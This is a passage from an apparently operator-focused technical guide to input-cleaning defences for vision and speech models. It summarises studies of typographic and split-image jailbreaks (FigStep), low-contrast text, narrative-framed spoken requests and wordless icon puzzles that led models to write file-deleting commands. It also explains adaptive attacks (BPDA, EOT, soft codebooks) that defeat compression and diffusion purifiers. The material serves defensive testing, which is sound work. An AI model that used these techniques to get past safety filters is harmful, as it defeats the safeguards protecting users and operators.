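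Speech recognisers have the same weakness, as Carlini and Wagner's attack and PhantomSound showed. Passing on only a transcript protects the main model from the waveform but leaves the recogniser exposed to it, so any audio cleaning has to come before recognition.

The tests of text recognisers used TrOCR, which dates from 2021, and a preliminary version of Tesseract from 2018, so they are poor guides to the recognisers that operators install today. Song and Shmatikov's images failed even on other recognisers of the same period, but someone with access to those recognisers could have computed new images for them. An operator needs test results for the exact recogniser and version in use.

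A successful attack on the recogniser may also be harder to detect than one on a model that sees the image, because the main model receives the word "decrease" as ordinary text and has no image to check it against. Operators who keep the original file can still investigate a complaint.

### Instructions that survive as text

Even an error-free recogniser will transcribe a hostile instruction, such as a line on a poster or a sentence in a voicemail. The main model may still follow the instruction as text, but the operator can run text filters over it before the model receives it.

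*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025) provides a test of such filters. The researchers wrote 500 requests that model providers prohibit, reworded them as headings for numbered lists and turned them into pictures of text. They sent each picture with a harmless typed message asking the model to fill in the list. Six open vision-language models produced prohibited content for 82.5% of the requests on average, compared with 44.8% when the researchers typed the original questions. A request counted as successful if any of five attempts worked.

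EasyOCR, an open-source recogniser, detected the text in 89% of the pictures. But when Gong and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 to filter the extracted text, it flagged only 40% as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged 30%. The text was harder to judge than to read because a short heading contains less evidence of bad intent than a full question, and the typed message that turned it into a request was innocuous. A filter should probably see the recognised text together with everything the user typed.

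The same applies when a user sends several images. In another version of the attack, Gong and colleagues spread the wording over several images, none of which looked harmful alone. Success rates rose from 28% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 18% to 70% for GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model. An operator who filters each image separately would miss this attack.

In these tests OCR served only as a check, and the main model still received the picture. A third version, with black text on a nearly black background, succeeded in 52 to 68% of cases on three models. If the recogniser misses such text, a system that uses OCR as a check lets the picture through, while a system that re-renders drops the text. But for third-party injections, more sensitive recognition can make things worse, because a recogniser that reads faint text well will pass on instructions the user never saw.

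#### Is typed text safer than a picture of it?

Re-rendering moves a request from the image channel to the text channel, so its value depends partly on which channel has the stronger safeguards. Gong and colleagues compared the channels on 50 requests, using the same wording in each. LLaVA complied with 92% of them when part of the wording was in a picture and 60% when all of it was typed. For MiniGPT-4, the rates were 90% and 30%. CogVLM's rate fell from 82% to zero, but it often responded to typed questions by saying that the image contained no information, so its result is weak evidence about safety. For the other two models, converting the pictures to text would probably have helped, because their safety training worked better on typed words.

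Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, found the opposite for some newer models. They sent 1,000 jailbreak prompts to four models as typed text and as images in 12 font sizes, and also tried ten visual conditions at 20 pixels. The table gives the share of prompts that succeeded.

| Model | Typed text | Image, most effective font size | Image at 20 pixels, heavily blurred |
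|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.0% | 75.5% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% | 25.2% |

For GPT-4o and Claude, turning the image into text could have made the attacks more successful. But the test did not include a recogniser, and some of the difference between the text and image results comes from the choice of prompts. One group of prompts contained computed character strings that other researchers had designed for typed input. These prompts worked on GPT-4o in 76.4% of cases as text and 4.9% as images. A recogniser would probably garble some of the strings. Balakrishnan and colleagues also switched off the providers' filters for the three commercial models, and those filters might have caught more of the typed prompts. An operator can check the effect on a particular model by sending it the same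 requests as images and as recogniser output, with the filters on.

Degrading the image instead of replacing it had little effect on attack success until the text became hard to read. Moderate blur lowered the success rate for Mistral only from 74.5% to 73.5%, and random noise had almost no effect on any of the four models. Text 6 pixels high rarely worked on GPT-4o or Claude but succeeded in 15% of cases on Mistral and 24% on Qwen. Rotating the text by 30 degrees roughly halved the success rate for Claude, Mistral and Qwen but made no difference for GPT-4o. The study did not measure how well the models read ordinary text under the same conditions.

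#### Spoken requests

Transcription removes only the attacks that depend on sound. In Feng and colleagues' tests, framing harmful spoken requests as narratives raised the rate of unsafe answers from 7.1% to 37.6%. Transcription would preserve this framing because it consists of words. The tests also varied echo, pitch and background noise, which transcription would remove unless they caused recognition errors, but these changes were less dangerous than the narrative framing.

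#### Instructions without words

NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes images that convey an instruction without containing any text. In a harmless demonstration, a model received pictures of a printer, a waving person and a globe, and wrote a program that prints "Hello, world". Other picture puzzles led to commands that read or deleted files. An OCR filter has no text to inspect in such an image, so it offers no protection if the model also receives the image itself. The post gives demonstrations but no success rates.

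Full re-rendering stops these puzzles because the icons never reach the main model, but it also discards every other picture, including the ones users want to ask about. For systems that need to process pictures, NVIDIA recommends checking the model's output before it can run code, open files or change a system, and requiring explicit confirmation for sensitive actions.

### What the text leaves out

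Some losses do not depend on the quality of the recogniser, because plain text has no place for the information.

| What the input contains | What the main model receives | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Layout, such as columns, tick boxes and crossings-out | Words in reading order | A price moves to the wrong item; a deleted clause looks valid |
| Charts | Titles, labels and any printed numbers | The model cannot tell which line rises |
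| Handwriting | A guess, or nothing, if the recogniser has learned only print | A doctor's note in the margin disappears |
| Formulas | A row of symbols | x² becomes x2, and a fraction loses its bar |
| Objects and scenes | Nothing, apart from any writing on them | The model cannot answer a question about a rash or a damaged part |
| Tone of voice | The words alone | Sarcasm reads as praise; "you're leaving" may be a question or a statement |
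| The speaker's identity | Unattributed sentences | The minutes of a meeting do not show who agreed |
| Background sound | Nothing | A caller's smoke alarm goes unmentioned |

Better software can recover some of this. A recogniser can report the position of each word on the page, mark up formulas or label the speakers in a meeting. A second model could describe the pictures. Each addition gives the attacker something else to manipulate, and a description of a picture is only as reliable as the model that wrote it. If the operator also passes on the original image, the guarantee no longer holds.

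Re-rendering therefore suits services that need only the words, such as a search index for printed letters or an assistant that takes dictated messages. It makes little sense for a service that describes photographs to blind users.

Even where words are all that matters, small error rates add up. Suppose a recogniser gets 1% of characters wrong and the errors are independent of one another. The probability that it reads all ten digits of an account number correctly is:

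0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

About one number in ten contains an error, or 96 in a batch of 1,000 invoices. The chance of reading all 22 characters of a British or German international bank account number correctly falls to 80%. To get 99% of ten-digit numbers right, the recogniser would need an error rate of about 0.1% per character.

Recognition errors tend to cluster where a page is smudged or out of focus. Compared with the same number of errors spread evenly, this leaves more numbers intact but puts several wrong digits in the damaged ones. A language model can usually correct "paymert" to "payment", but nothing in the surrounding text shows that a 3 should have been an 8. Some numbers include check digits, which are calculated from the other digits and reveal most misreadings. Amounts, dates and doses have none, so the operator has to compare the text with the original file or ask the user.

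## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows it

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the accuracy that a skilled attacker would leave, because a better attack might succeed on images where the tester's attack failed. The gap can be very large. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, put JPEG compression in front of an image classifier and allowed changes of up to 4 of 255 brightness levels. The classifier was right on 65.7% of the images when the attacker ignored the compression, but on only 5.2% when the attacker accounted for it.

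### How an attack search fails

Most of the tests below use projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves the attacked input in small steps:

xᵢ₊₁ = Π( xᵢ + α · sign ∇L(f(g(xᵢ)), y) )

L is the loss, y is the right answer and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel or audio sample. Π then moves any value outside the perturbation budget back to its edge.

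The search depends on the gradient ∇L, which a cleaning step g can disrupt. Rounding makes the output flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero there. Random noise changes the gradient's direction on every run. In a purifier with many steps, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large as it is passed back to the input. These effects stop the search from finding inputs that fool the model, but those inputs still exist, and an attacker with a better method can find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) made this problem widely known.

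In 2017, Shin and Song built a version of JPEG with a usable gradient, and according to Räber and colleagues this was enough to bypass the JPEG defence entirely. Athalye and colleagues later used two tools that apply more generally and are still standard.

### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real cleaning step forwards and uses a smooth substitute, g′, only to calculate the gradient:

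∇ₓL ≈ J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), with u = g(x)

J(x) lists how much each output value of g′ changes when each input value changes. The simplest substitute is the identity, g′(x) = x, which treats cleaning as if it did nothing. J then drops out of the formula, so the attacker calculates the gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the uncleaned one.

With a divisor of 16, JPEG restores a coefficient of 35 as 32. Raising the coefficient to 36 still gives 32, so the true gradient is zero and the search stalls. The identity substitute treats the output as rising by 1 whenever the input does. Although this is wrong at almost every value, it is right on average, because the output rises by 16 for every 16 the input rises. The search therefore keeps raising the coefficient until it passes 40, where the output jumps to 48.

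An attack is stronger when its substitute imitates the defence more closely. Against JPEG at a budget of 4/255, Räber and colleagues' identity attack left 18.7% accuracy. Replacing the identity with a small network they trained to imitate JPEG lowered accuracy to 5.2%.

The identity works poorly for cleaning steps that change the image a lot. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that blurring and JPEG stay close to the identity even on ordinary images, but diffusion purifiers do not. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) similarly reports that purification moved small attacked photographs further from the originals, increasing the straight-line distance from about 1.1 to 3.6.

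### Expectation over transformation

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. If r stands for the random choices in the cleaning step, the attacker averages the gradient over K separate draws:

∇ₓ E[L(f(gᵣ(x)), y)] ≈ (1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓL(f(gᵣₖ(x)), y)

With randomly placed crops, for example, brightening a pixel may help the attack under one crop, while darkening it may help under the next. Averaging cancels most of these differences and leaves the changes that help under most crops. Qin and colleagues applied the same idea to audio attacks, using simulated rooms. The computation required grows in proportion to K, which is 20 in several of the studies below.

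A test can use both tools and still be weak. Räber and colleagues complain that researchers often make no honest effort to break their own defences. They cite *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) for the principle that an attacker studies the defence and tailors the attack to it, which may mean changing the quantity the attack maximises.

### Realistic image codecs

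Räber and colleagues applied this principle to JPEG and several neural image codecs, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 classifier. Some of the codecs aim for low distortion, which means staying close to the original. Others aim for realism, which means that their output as a whole is hard to tell apart from natural photographs. A realistic codec may replace a tree's leaves with different but equally plausible ones. Two of the codecs, CRDR and MRIC, have an adjustable realism setting.

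The table shows the percentage of images the classifier got right. The attacks had a budget of 4/255. HiFiC is the realistic counterpart of Hyperprior. For JPEG, the fourth column uses a smooth version of the codec.

| Codec | No attack | Attack that ignores the codec | Gradient through the codec | BPDA, identity | BPDA, trained substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3 | 65.7 | 8.7 | 18.7 | 5.2 |
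| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 48.8 | 78.8 | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 59.5 | 11.8 | 44.7 | 24.0 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.9 | 16.3 | 39.4 | 29.0 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 59.8 | 35.9 | 56.4 | 47.6 |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.8 | 51.0 | 26.7 | Not tested | Not tested |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.1 | 59.3 | 39.0 | Not tested | Not tested |

At 8/255, the strongest attack on JPEG left 0.24% accuracy. MRIC at high realism kept 21.1%, and CRDR was level with it at 21.2%.

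Hyperprior is a clear example of hidden gradients. An attack that used its gradient did no damage, while one that ignored the codec cut accuracy to 48.8%. An attacker who knows the codec can always choose to ignore it, so knowing it can't be a disadvantage, and the gradient must have been useless. Räber and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the gradient with random numbers, which made almost no difference. When the attack used the trained substitute, accuracy fell to 1.0%.

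They argue that the realistic codecs are different. Raising the realism setting steadily improved robust accuracy, and on CRDR, attacks using the true gradient were the strongest or close to it, as expected when a defence isn't hiding its gradients. They also measured how jagged the loss is around attacked images, since a jagged loss misleads the attacker's search. It was about equally jagged at low realism (0.33 on their measure) and high realism (0.32). They think realism helps because the output avoids artefacts the classifier has never seen and the invented detail covers the attacker's changes.

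The attacks in the table ran for only 10 steps. Räber and colleagues also ran longer attacks on CRDR, using a sample of 5,000 images. At high realism, accuracy at 4/255 was 36.1% after 10 steps, 23.3% after 50, 20.8% after 100 and 19.2% after 400, so nearly half of the protection in the short test was due to the attacker stopping early. At low realism, accuracy fell from 16.2% after 10 steps to 7.7% after 400. Realism still helped after allowing for the lower clean accuracy at low realism. After 400 steps, the classifier kept 31% of its correct answers at high realism and 17% at low realism.

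MRIC's 39.0% deserves even more caution, because Räber and colleagues never tried BPDA or longer attacks on it. Both CRDR settings also had a loss about six times as jagged as the bare classifier's, so each may hide some of the gradient. The study leaves out codecs based on diffusion models, which are the most realistic, because they require too much computation. Realistic compression also did not strengthen classifiers already trained to resist attacks. When the researchers put CRDR in front of 11 of them, accuracy fell for every one.

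An earlier proposed defence compressed and restored each image several times. Räber and colleagues found that most of its apparent strength came from hiding gradients from the attacker, because robust accuracy dropped sharply when they computed the attack through fewer rounds of compression. An attack computed on a simplified copy of a defence can therefore work better than one computed on the defence itself.

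### Neural audio codecs

Prescott and colleagues found the same problem in audio. They placed three neural codecs (EnCodec, DAC and Mimi) in front of two speech recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, and varied the number of codebooks from 2 to 32. They ran each attack for 100 steps to cause as many transcription errors as possible. They tested the uninformed attack on 1,000 recordings and the informed ones on 500 of these.

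When the attacker did not know about the defence, the word error rate was often lowest at a medium number of codebooks. With the perturbation limited to 0.001 of full scale, the attack raised Whisper's word error rate from 5.3% to 38.5%, and the neural codecs lowered it to between 9% and 11%. By contrast, MP3 raised wav2vec 2.0's word error rate from 10.06% to 17.51%.

The first informed attack combined BPDA, which treated the defence as the identity function when computing gradients, with EOT over eight slightly noisy copies of the recording. The neural codecs seemed to withstand it. With EnCodec in front of Whisper, the word error rate was 7.1%, compared with 10.5% under the uninformed attack, even though the informed attacker could make changes five times as large. With MP3 and the same larger limit on changes, the word error rate was 59.2%, so the attack could work. It failed on the neural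 codecs because the identity function contains no information about which codebook entry the codec will choose.

Prescott and colleagues then replaced the hard choice of the nearest entry with a weighted mixture of all entries. For an encoded value r and entries e₁, e₂ and so on, the weight of entry j is:

wⱼ = exp(−‖r − eⱼ‖² / τ) / Σₗ exp(−‖r − eₗ‖² / τ)

The temperature τ controls how evenly the weights are spread across the codebook entries. Suppose a codebook contains 0, 5 and 10. The real codec turns both 7.3 and 7.4 into 5, so the attacker learns nothing from the change. With τ = 1, the mixture gives about 5.6 for 7.3 and 6.3 for 7.4, so the attacker can see that raising the input moves the output towards 10. The attack lowers τ from about 1 to 0.1 as it runs, which brings the mixture closer to the real codec's output. The final test always uses the real codec.

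This attack caused far more errors at small and medium depths, and the apparent best depth largely disappeared. For most combinations of codec and recogniser, the word error rate levelled off or fell as the number of codebooks rose, though DAC with Whisper was an exception. An operator who chose the depth from the test with an uninformed attacker would have picked a setting with no particular advantage against an attacker who knew about the codec.

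Even this may understate what an attacker could do, because Prescott and colleagues used one schedule for τ instead of tuning it for each codec. They tested only the smaller versions of the two recognisers on clear recordings of read speech, and did not try to make the recognisers output a chosen phrase.

### The dispute over diffusion purification

Diffusion purifiers are the hardest cleaning steps to test. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles: vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and a large amount of randomness. Calculating an exact gradient in the usual way means storing the intermediate results of every denoising step. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) gives the example of a 2-gigabyte model that needs up to 25 gigabytes for five steps, and DiffPure uses dozens of steps.

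DiffPure's evaluation avoided the memory problem by using the adjoint method, which calculates the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. The reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the set of tiny photographs, was 70.64% at a budget of 8/255.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, argued that the adjoint method is exact in theory but depends in practice on the accuracy of the equation solver. They instead computed the gradient through a shorter denoising process that removes the same noise in fewer, larger steps. DiffPure's accuracy on 512 images fell from 74.4% under the adjoint attack to 46.8% under theirs. Accuracy with GDMP, a similar purifier, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1%.

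Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, was weaker here than plain PGD with EOT. AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.6% accuracy. Against SODEF, a defence that does not use diffusion, the adjoint attack left 57.8% accuracy, which looked better than the undefended classifier's 53.7%. Attacking with the direct gradient left 49.3%, so SODEF had made the classifier slightly easier to attack.

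#### Exact gradients

*ADBM* (2024) points out that Lee and Kim's shortened process still gives only an approximate gradient. According to Liu and Wei, *ADBM*'s own estimate for DiffPure was 45.83%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) calculated exact gradients by checkpointing, which stores only a few intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculates the rest during the backward pass.

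*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) combines checkpointing with more careful scoring. The method roughly doubles computing time but keeps memory use constant, however many steps the purifier takes. On 510 CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure's robust accuracy under this attack was 42.75%. A purifier based on an energy-based model, a different kind of generative model, scored 6.08%, compared with 54.9% in an earlier test with BPDA.

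On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255 and a ResNet-50 classifier, DiffPure's originally reported robust accuracy was 40.93%. Du and colleagues measured 22%, but on only 100 images, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 31%. Their images were not unusually difficult, since accuracy without an attack was higher than in the original study.

Poor scoring can also make a defence look too weak. A randomised purifier may fail on one run and succeed on the next, so a tester who counts an attack as successful the first time the purifier fails overstates the attack's strength. Du and colleagues therefore saved the attacked images, purified each one 50 times and used the average prediction. When they attacked DiffPure with the *DiffAttack* software and scored it this way, robust accuracy was 61.57%, compared with a published 46.88%.

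#### Does randomness count as protection?

Liu and Wei argue that even EOT with exact gradients is too weak, because it targets the average of many random draws, while the model receives the result of a single draw. EOT's perturbations had a correlation of only 0.17 with those of an attacker who knew the draw in advance, on a scale where 1 means identical. When they used the same random numbers for the attack and the test, robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet.

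The table brings the CIFAR-10 results together. Samples and software differ between the studies, so small differences mean little.

| Attack on a diffusion purifier, budget 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA with the identity, and EOT (Du and colleagues) | 86.1% |
| Adjoint method (DiffPure's designers) | 70.6% |
| Fewer denoising steps, and EOT (Lee and Kim) | 46.8% |
| Exact gradient, and EOT (Du and colleagues) | 42.8% |
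| Random numbers known to the attacker (Liu and Wei) | 23.7% |

Liu and Wei treat the last figure as the purifier's real robustness and the rest as an effect of hidden gradients. Which figure an operator should use depends on how the service works. If the server draws new random numbers for every request and the attacker gets one try, the attacker can't prepare for the exact draw, and a figure in the forties is more realistic. If the random seed is fixed or predictable, the lower figure applies.

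Repeated tries also weaken the protection. If an attacked image gets past the purifier on 20% of random draws, an attacker who can submit it ten times has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

#### Newer claims

*Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a purifier that adds more noise to the parts of the image that the classifier relies on most. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.7% under BPDA with EOT, 80.5% under AutoAttack and 59.4% under PGD with EOT. The main alternative to purification is to train the classifier on attacked images. One classifier trained this way scored 63.4% under AutoAttack and 65.9% under PGD. The purifier was well ahead under AutoAttack but behind in the PGD comparison, where it faced PGD with EOT, the stronger of the two attacks on purifiers.

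Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested a faster version of the same purifier in front of an AI agent that picks products from a web page. The attacker could change one product photo by up to 64 brightness levels. The agent chose correctly on 85% of pages with the purifier, compared with at most 40% with JPEG compression, added noise or colour reduction. The comparison used settings for these alternatives that reduced accuracy on ordinary pages no more than the purifier did. The attacker knew the agent's model but not the purifier, so the test doesn't show how well the purifier would work against an attacker who knew about it.

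Lee and Kim proposed their own improved purifier and tested it only with the attack that had defeated DiffPure. In a small test, Räber and colleagues reduced the new purifier's accuracy to about 20% at 8/255.

Some newer purifiers, such as Dou and colleagues' masked-reconstruction method, adjust the image by running their own optimisation. *TARO* (2026) warns that an attacker's gradient has to pass through this inner optimisation, including how the inner gradients change with the input. Software that treats the inner gradients as constants produces a weaker attack, even if the tester describes it as fully informed.

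### A test procedure

An operator can put these lessons together as follows.

1. Write down in words what the attacker knows and can do. This includes access to the model, the cleaning step, its settings and its random numbers, as well as the number of tries. Labels are ambiguous. For Räber and colleagues, a "gray-box" attacker can run the defence but not calculate its gradient, while for Lin and colleagues a "grey-box" attacker does not know that the defence exists.

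2. Run the controls, both with and without cleaning. They are ordinary inputs, inputs with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack, and an attack that ignores the cleaning. In Prescott and colleagues' tests without a codec, random noise at the largest budget left Whisper's word error rate at 6.1%, while the attack raised it to 95.5%. If noise does as much harm as the attack, the test measures only how well the model copes with noise.

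3. Attack the whole pipeline with the real settings. Use the exact gradient where possible, add BPDA with a trained substitute, and use EOT if anything is random. Prepare the attack for a range of settings that includes the operator's own. Lin and colleagues first prepared attacks for JPEG qualities from 60 to 95 and tested them on a smooth version of JPEG at quality 20, where the model kept 70.6% accuracy on questions about text in photographs. Adding an attack prepared for qualities from 10 to 95 lowered this to 58.5%.

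4. Increase the number of steps until the result stops changing. Lin and colleagues run 60 steps and then check what happens after 180. Increase the budget as well, even beyond anything realistic. An attacker who can change every pixel completely can replace the picture, so accuracy has to approach zero eventually. If it doesn't, the search is broken.

5. Plot the quantity that the attack is trying to raise or lower. In Prescott and colleagues' experiments it barely moved under the identity attack and moved much more under the mixture attack, which exposed the weak test without any need to know the true robustness.

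6. Try attacks that need no gradient through the defence. In a transfer attack, the tester computes the perturbation on another model, or on the same model without cleaning, and submits the result. In a query-only attack, the tester sends slightly different inputs and compares the outputs. If the service returns scores, the slope of the loss in a random direction u is roughly [L(x + hu) − L(x − hu)] / 2h for a small h. Other query attacks need only the final label. These methods take many queries, but hidden gradients do not stop them.

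7. Score the saved inputs again with fresh random numbers and many repetitions, then take the worst result for each input across all attacks. If one attack breaks 40 of 100 images and another breaks a different 40, robust accuracy is 20%, although each attack alone suggests 60%.

An operator who rents a model cannot calculate its gradients, so the best available test is to run steps 3 to 5 on a similar open model behind the same cleaning step, then send the resulting inputs to the rented model.

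The table lists signs that a test is too weak, with examples from the studies above.

| Warning sign | Example | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| An informed attack does worse than an uninformed one | Hyperprior: 78.8% accuracy against 48.8% | BPDA with a trained substitute |
| Random numbers work as well as the gradient | Hyperprior, 400 steps at 8/255: 78.7% with random numbers, 79.2% with the gradient | A different way of calculating the gradient |
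| Accuracy stays high at a very large budget | Hyperprior at 16/255: still 77.8% after 400 steps | Transfer and query-only attacks |
| Accuracy is still falling when the attack stops | CRDR, high realism: 36.1% after 10 steps, 19.2% after 400 | More steps |
| The attack's objective hardly moves | Neural audio codecs under BPDA with the identity | A substitute that imitates the codec's choices |
| Standard attacks disagree widely | Pei and colleagues' purifier: 59.4 to 86.7% | Exact gradients; report the lowest figure |
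| The result changes from run to run | Du and colleagues, three runs on the same 60 images: 48.3 to 58.3% | More purifications per image, and more images |

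## Measuring the loss on ordinary images and recordings

Most people who use a service are not attacking it, so a small loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs can do more harm than the attacks. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial and cleaning lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by one percentage point, the service gives about 100 extra wrong answers for every attack it receives. The operator has to measure this loss on the deployed model and on users' actual tasks. Quality scores for the cleaned files are a poor substitute, because cleaning can raise these scores and still cause the model to make more errors.

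### A denoiser that made four recognisers worse

Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, tested whether removing noise helps speech recognisers transcribe medical consultations. Employees of EkaCare, the Indian health-technology company where the researchers work, acted out the consultations, mostly in English. The researchers made nine noisy copies of each of 500 recordings by adding hospital background sound, short bursts such as door slams, or random hiss, at one of three levels. They transcribed all ten versions with four recognisers, before and after denoising.

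The denoiser, MetricGAN+, cuts a recording into short slices and turns down the frequencies in each slice that its network classifies as noise. It is trained to score well on automatic measures of how good speech sounds to people. The researchers converted equivalents such as "5mg" and "five milligrams" to the same form before counting errors, so that differences in format would not be included.

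The word error rate rose in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points, with a median rise of 3.3. The table shows the results at the highest level of each kind of noise.

| Recogniser | Background noise: before / after denoising | Short bursts: before / after | Random hiss: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large-v3 (OpenAI) | 8.82% / 25.83% | 8.0% / 17.68% | 16.19% / 51.11% |
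| Parakeet (NVIDIA) | 10.86% / 16.79% | 10.05% / 13.29% | 15.58% / 27.48% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 (Google) | 7.34% / 12.32% | 6.42% / 9.52% | 11.2% / 57.77% |
| Parrotlet-a (EkaCare) | 4.22% / 9.24% | 3.49% / 6.88% | 7.69% / 22.46% |

Denoising often harmed transcription more than the noise did. The loudest hiss raised Whisper's error rate by about 10 points, and removing it added another 35. Even on the original recordings, denoising raised the error rate by 1.3 to 3.2 points. Operators who add random noise to disrupt a perturbation and then remove it with an ordinary denoiser could increase errors in the same way.

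Chondhekar and colleagues suggest two explanations. Modern recognisers learn from large collections of noisy recordings, so they may already cope with noise and need some of the detail that a denoiser removes. Denoising may also leave distortions that people barely notice but that rarely occur in natural speech.

The study covers one denoiser, one kind of conversation and mainly Indian English. The researchers added the noise by computer, which leaves out the echo of a real clinic. EkaCare's own recogniser made the fewest errors, and the company's interest in that ranking calls for caution. This interest matters less for the main result, because EkaCare's recogniser got worse too. The study reports no significance tests, and its 40 combinations reuse the same 500 recordings, so they are not independent. Chance could contribute to the smallest differences but is very unlikely to explain a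 rise from 9% to 26%.

### A better signal and a worse transcript

Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026), in *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, found the same problem with a newer kind of tool. SAM-Audio, a model from Meta, extracts a sound that the user describes in words, in this case speech. The researchers ran 929 Bengali clips from travel videos and 824 noisy English clips through its smallest version, then transcribed the output with five sizes of Whisper.

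The English clips had clean originals for comparison. SAM-Audio brought 72% of the clips closer to their originals and raised the average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of that closeness, from 32.28 to 35.99 dB. But it also doubled the word error rate of Whisper's "base" version, from 10.53% to 21.66%. The rate rose from 16.12% to 26.63% for the "tiny" version and from 18.65% to 27.43% for "medium". On the Bengali clips, the error rate of Whisper large-v3 rose from 65.83% to 77.35%.

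Only these four comparisons are useful, because in the other six the word error rate was above 100% before any processing. One of those six, Whisper large-v3 on English, had a rate of 119%. This suggests a fault in the set-up, since Chondhekar and colleagues measured no more than about 16% for the same version on noisy speech.

The signal measure and the error rate can give conflicting results because the signal measure depends mostly on the loudest sounds. A consonant such as "f" carries little energy, so removing it hardly changes the signal score but can change the word. The measure also doesn't show how a recording sounds to people, as Islam and colleagues point out.

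In *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence*, Vishnoi, Khurana and colleagues (2026) describe an "Enhancement Trap", in which denoising makes speech sound cleaner to people but harder for speech recognisers to transcribe. On police body-camera footage and similar recordings, the word error rate was 29.75% with only loudness normalisation. It rose to 36.98% with the denoiser DeepFilterNet and 45.04% with a second denoiser. The test used only eight recordings, totalling about 31 minutes.

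Their solution gives each task its own copy of the audio. The recogniser gets the normalised recording, and the software that works out who is speaking gets the denoised one. The principle is sensible, but their figures support only keeping denoised audio from the recogniser, not giving it to the other software. When they used DeepFilterNet for both tasks, the error in assigning speech to speakers also rose, from 41.1% to 44.1%.

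### When enhancement helps

*Parallel Time-Band Mixing with Learned Observation-Adding for Robust ASR Front-Ends* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to improve Whisper's accuracy without changing the recogniser. The table shows word error rates on a standard set of real noisy recordings, including those for DPARN, an older enhancement network.

| Processing | Whisper Tiny | Whisper Medium | Whisper Large |
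|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.03% | 8.63% | 6.69% |
| DPARN | 32.97% | 8.84% | 7.56% |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 26.07% | 8.11% | 6.24% |

Enhancement with DPARN helped the smallest recogniser and harmed the two larger ones. Recognisers that handle noise poorly can gain more from enhancement, so enhancement that helps a small test model may harm the larger model an operator uses.

Shen and colleagues also trained their network separately for each benchmark, with noise and recording conditions chosen to suit it. Chondhekar and colleagues and Islam and colleagues used tools off the shelf. Another difference is that Shen and colleagues mix some of the original recording back in:

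output = ω · original + (1 − ω) · enhanced

A small network sets the weight ω for each recording. With Whisper Large, the word error rate was 6.60% without mixing, 6.42% with ω fixed at 0.2, and 6.24% with ω set per recording. Mixing restores some of the speech that enhancement removes and dilutes the distortions it adds. *Lightweight Front-end Enhancement for Robust ASR via Frame Resampling and Sub-Band Pruning* (2025) uses the same formula but tunes ω by hand on a validation set.

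When used for input cleaning, mixing the original back in also restores part of any attack. At ω = 0.2, a fifth of the perturbation's amplitude returns, leaving it only 14 dB quieter than before cleaning. None of these enhancement studies tested attacked recordings, so an operator who mixes in the original has to repeat the adaptive attack with the mixing in place.

Training the recogniser can also remove the benefit of enhancement. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports that enhancement helped an unmodified Whisper transcribe dysarthric speech, which is hard to understand because the speaker has trouble controlling the muscles used for speech. After further training on dysarthric speech, Whisper transcribed it much better, and enhancement no longer helped.

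### Small print

In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) measured how much detail seven current vision-language models receive after the provider resizes an image. They printed random five-character codes at ten sizes on blank images of up to 8,000 by 6,000 pixels and found the letter height at which each model read half the codes.

For Claude Sonnet 5.5, this height was 4.2 pixels in the smallest picture, which the service did not shrink, and 12.0 pixels in the largest. When the researchers applied the stricter size limit of earlier Claude models, the required height in the largest picture rose to 21.3 pixels. That is an increase by a factor of 1.78, close to the factor of 1.74 by which the limit shrinks the picture in each direction. The match was less close for the second-largest picture, where the required height grew by a factor of about 1.55.

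An operator can use this to estimate the effect of a planned reduction. Capital letters in 6-point print are about 1.5 mm tall, or 17 to 18 pixels in a scan at 300 dots per inch. Reducing the scan to a quarter of its width and height leaves them about 4.4 pixels tall, close to the height at which most of the seven models failed on half of the codes. Account numbers, like these codes, lack context that would help a model read them.

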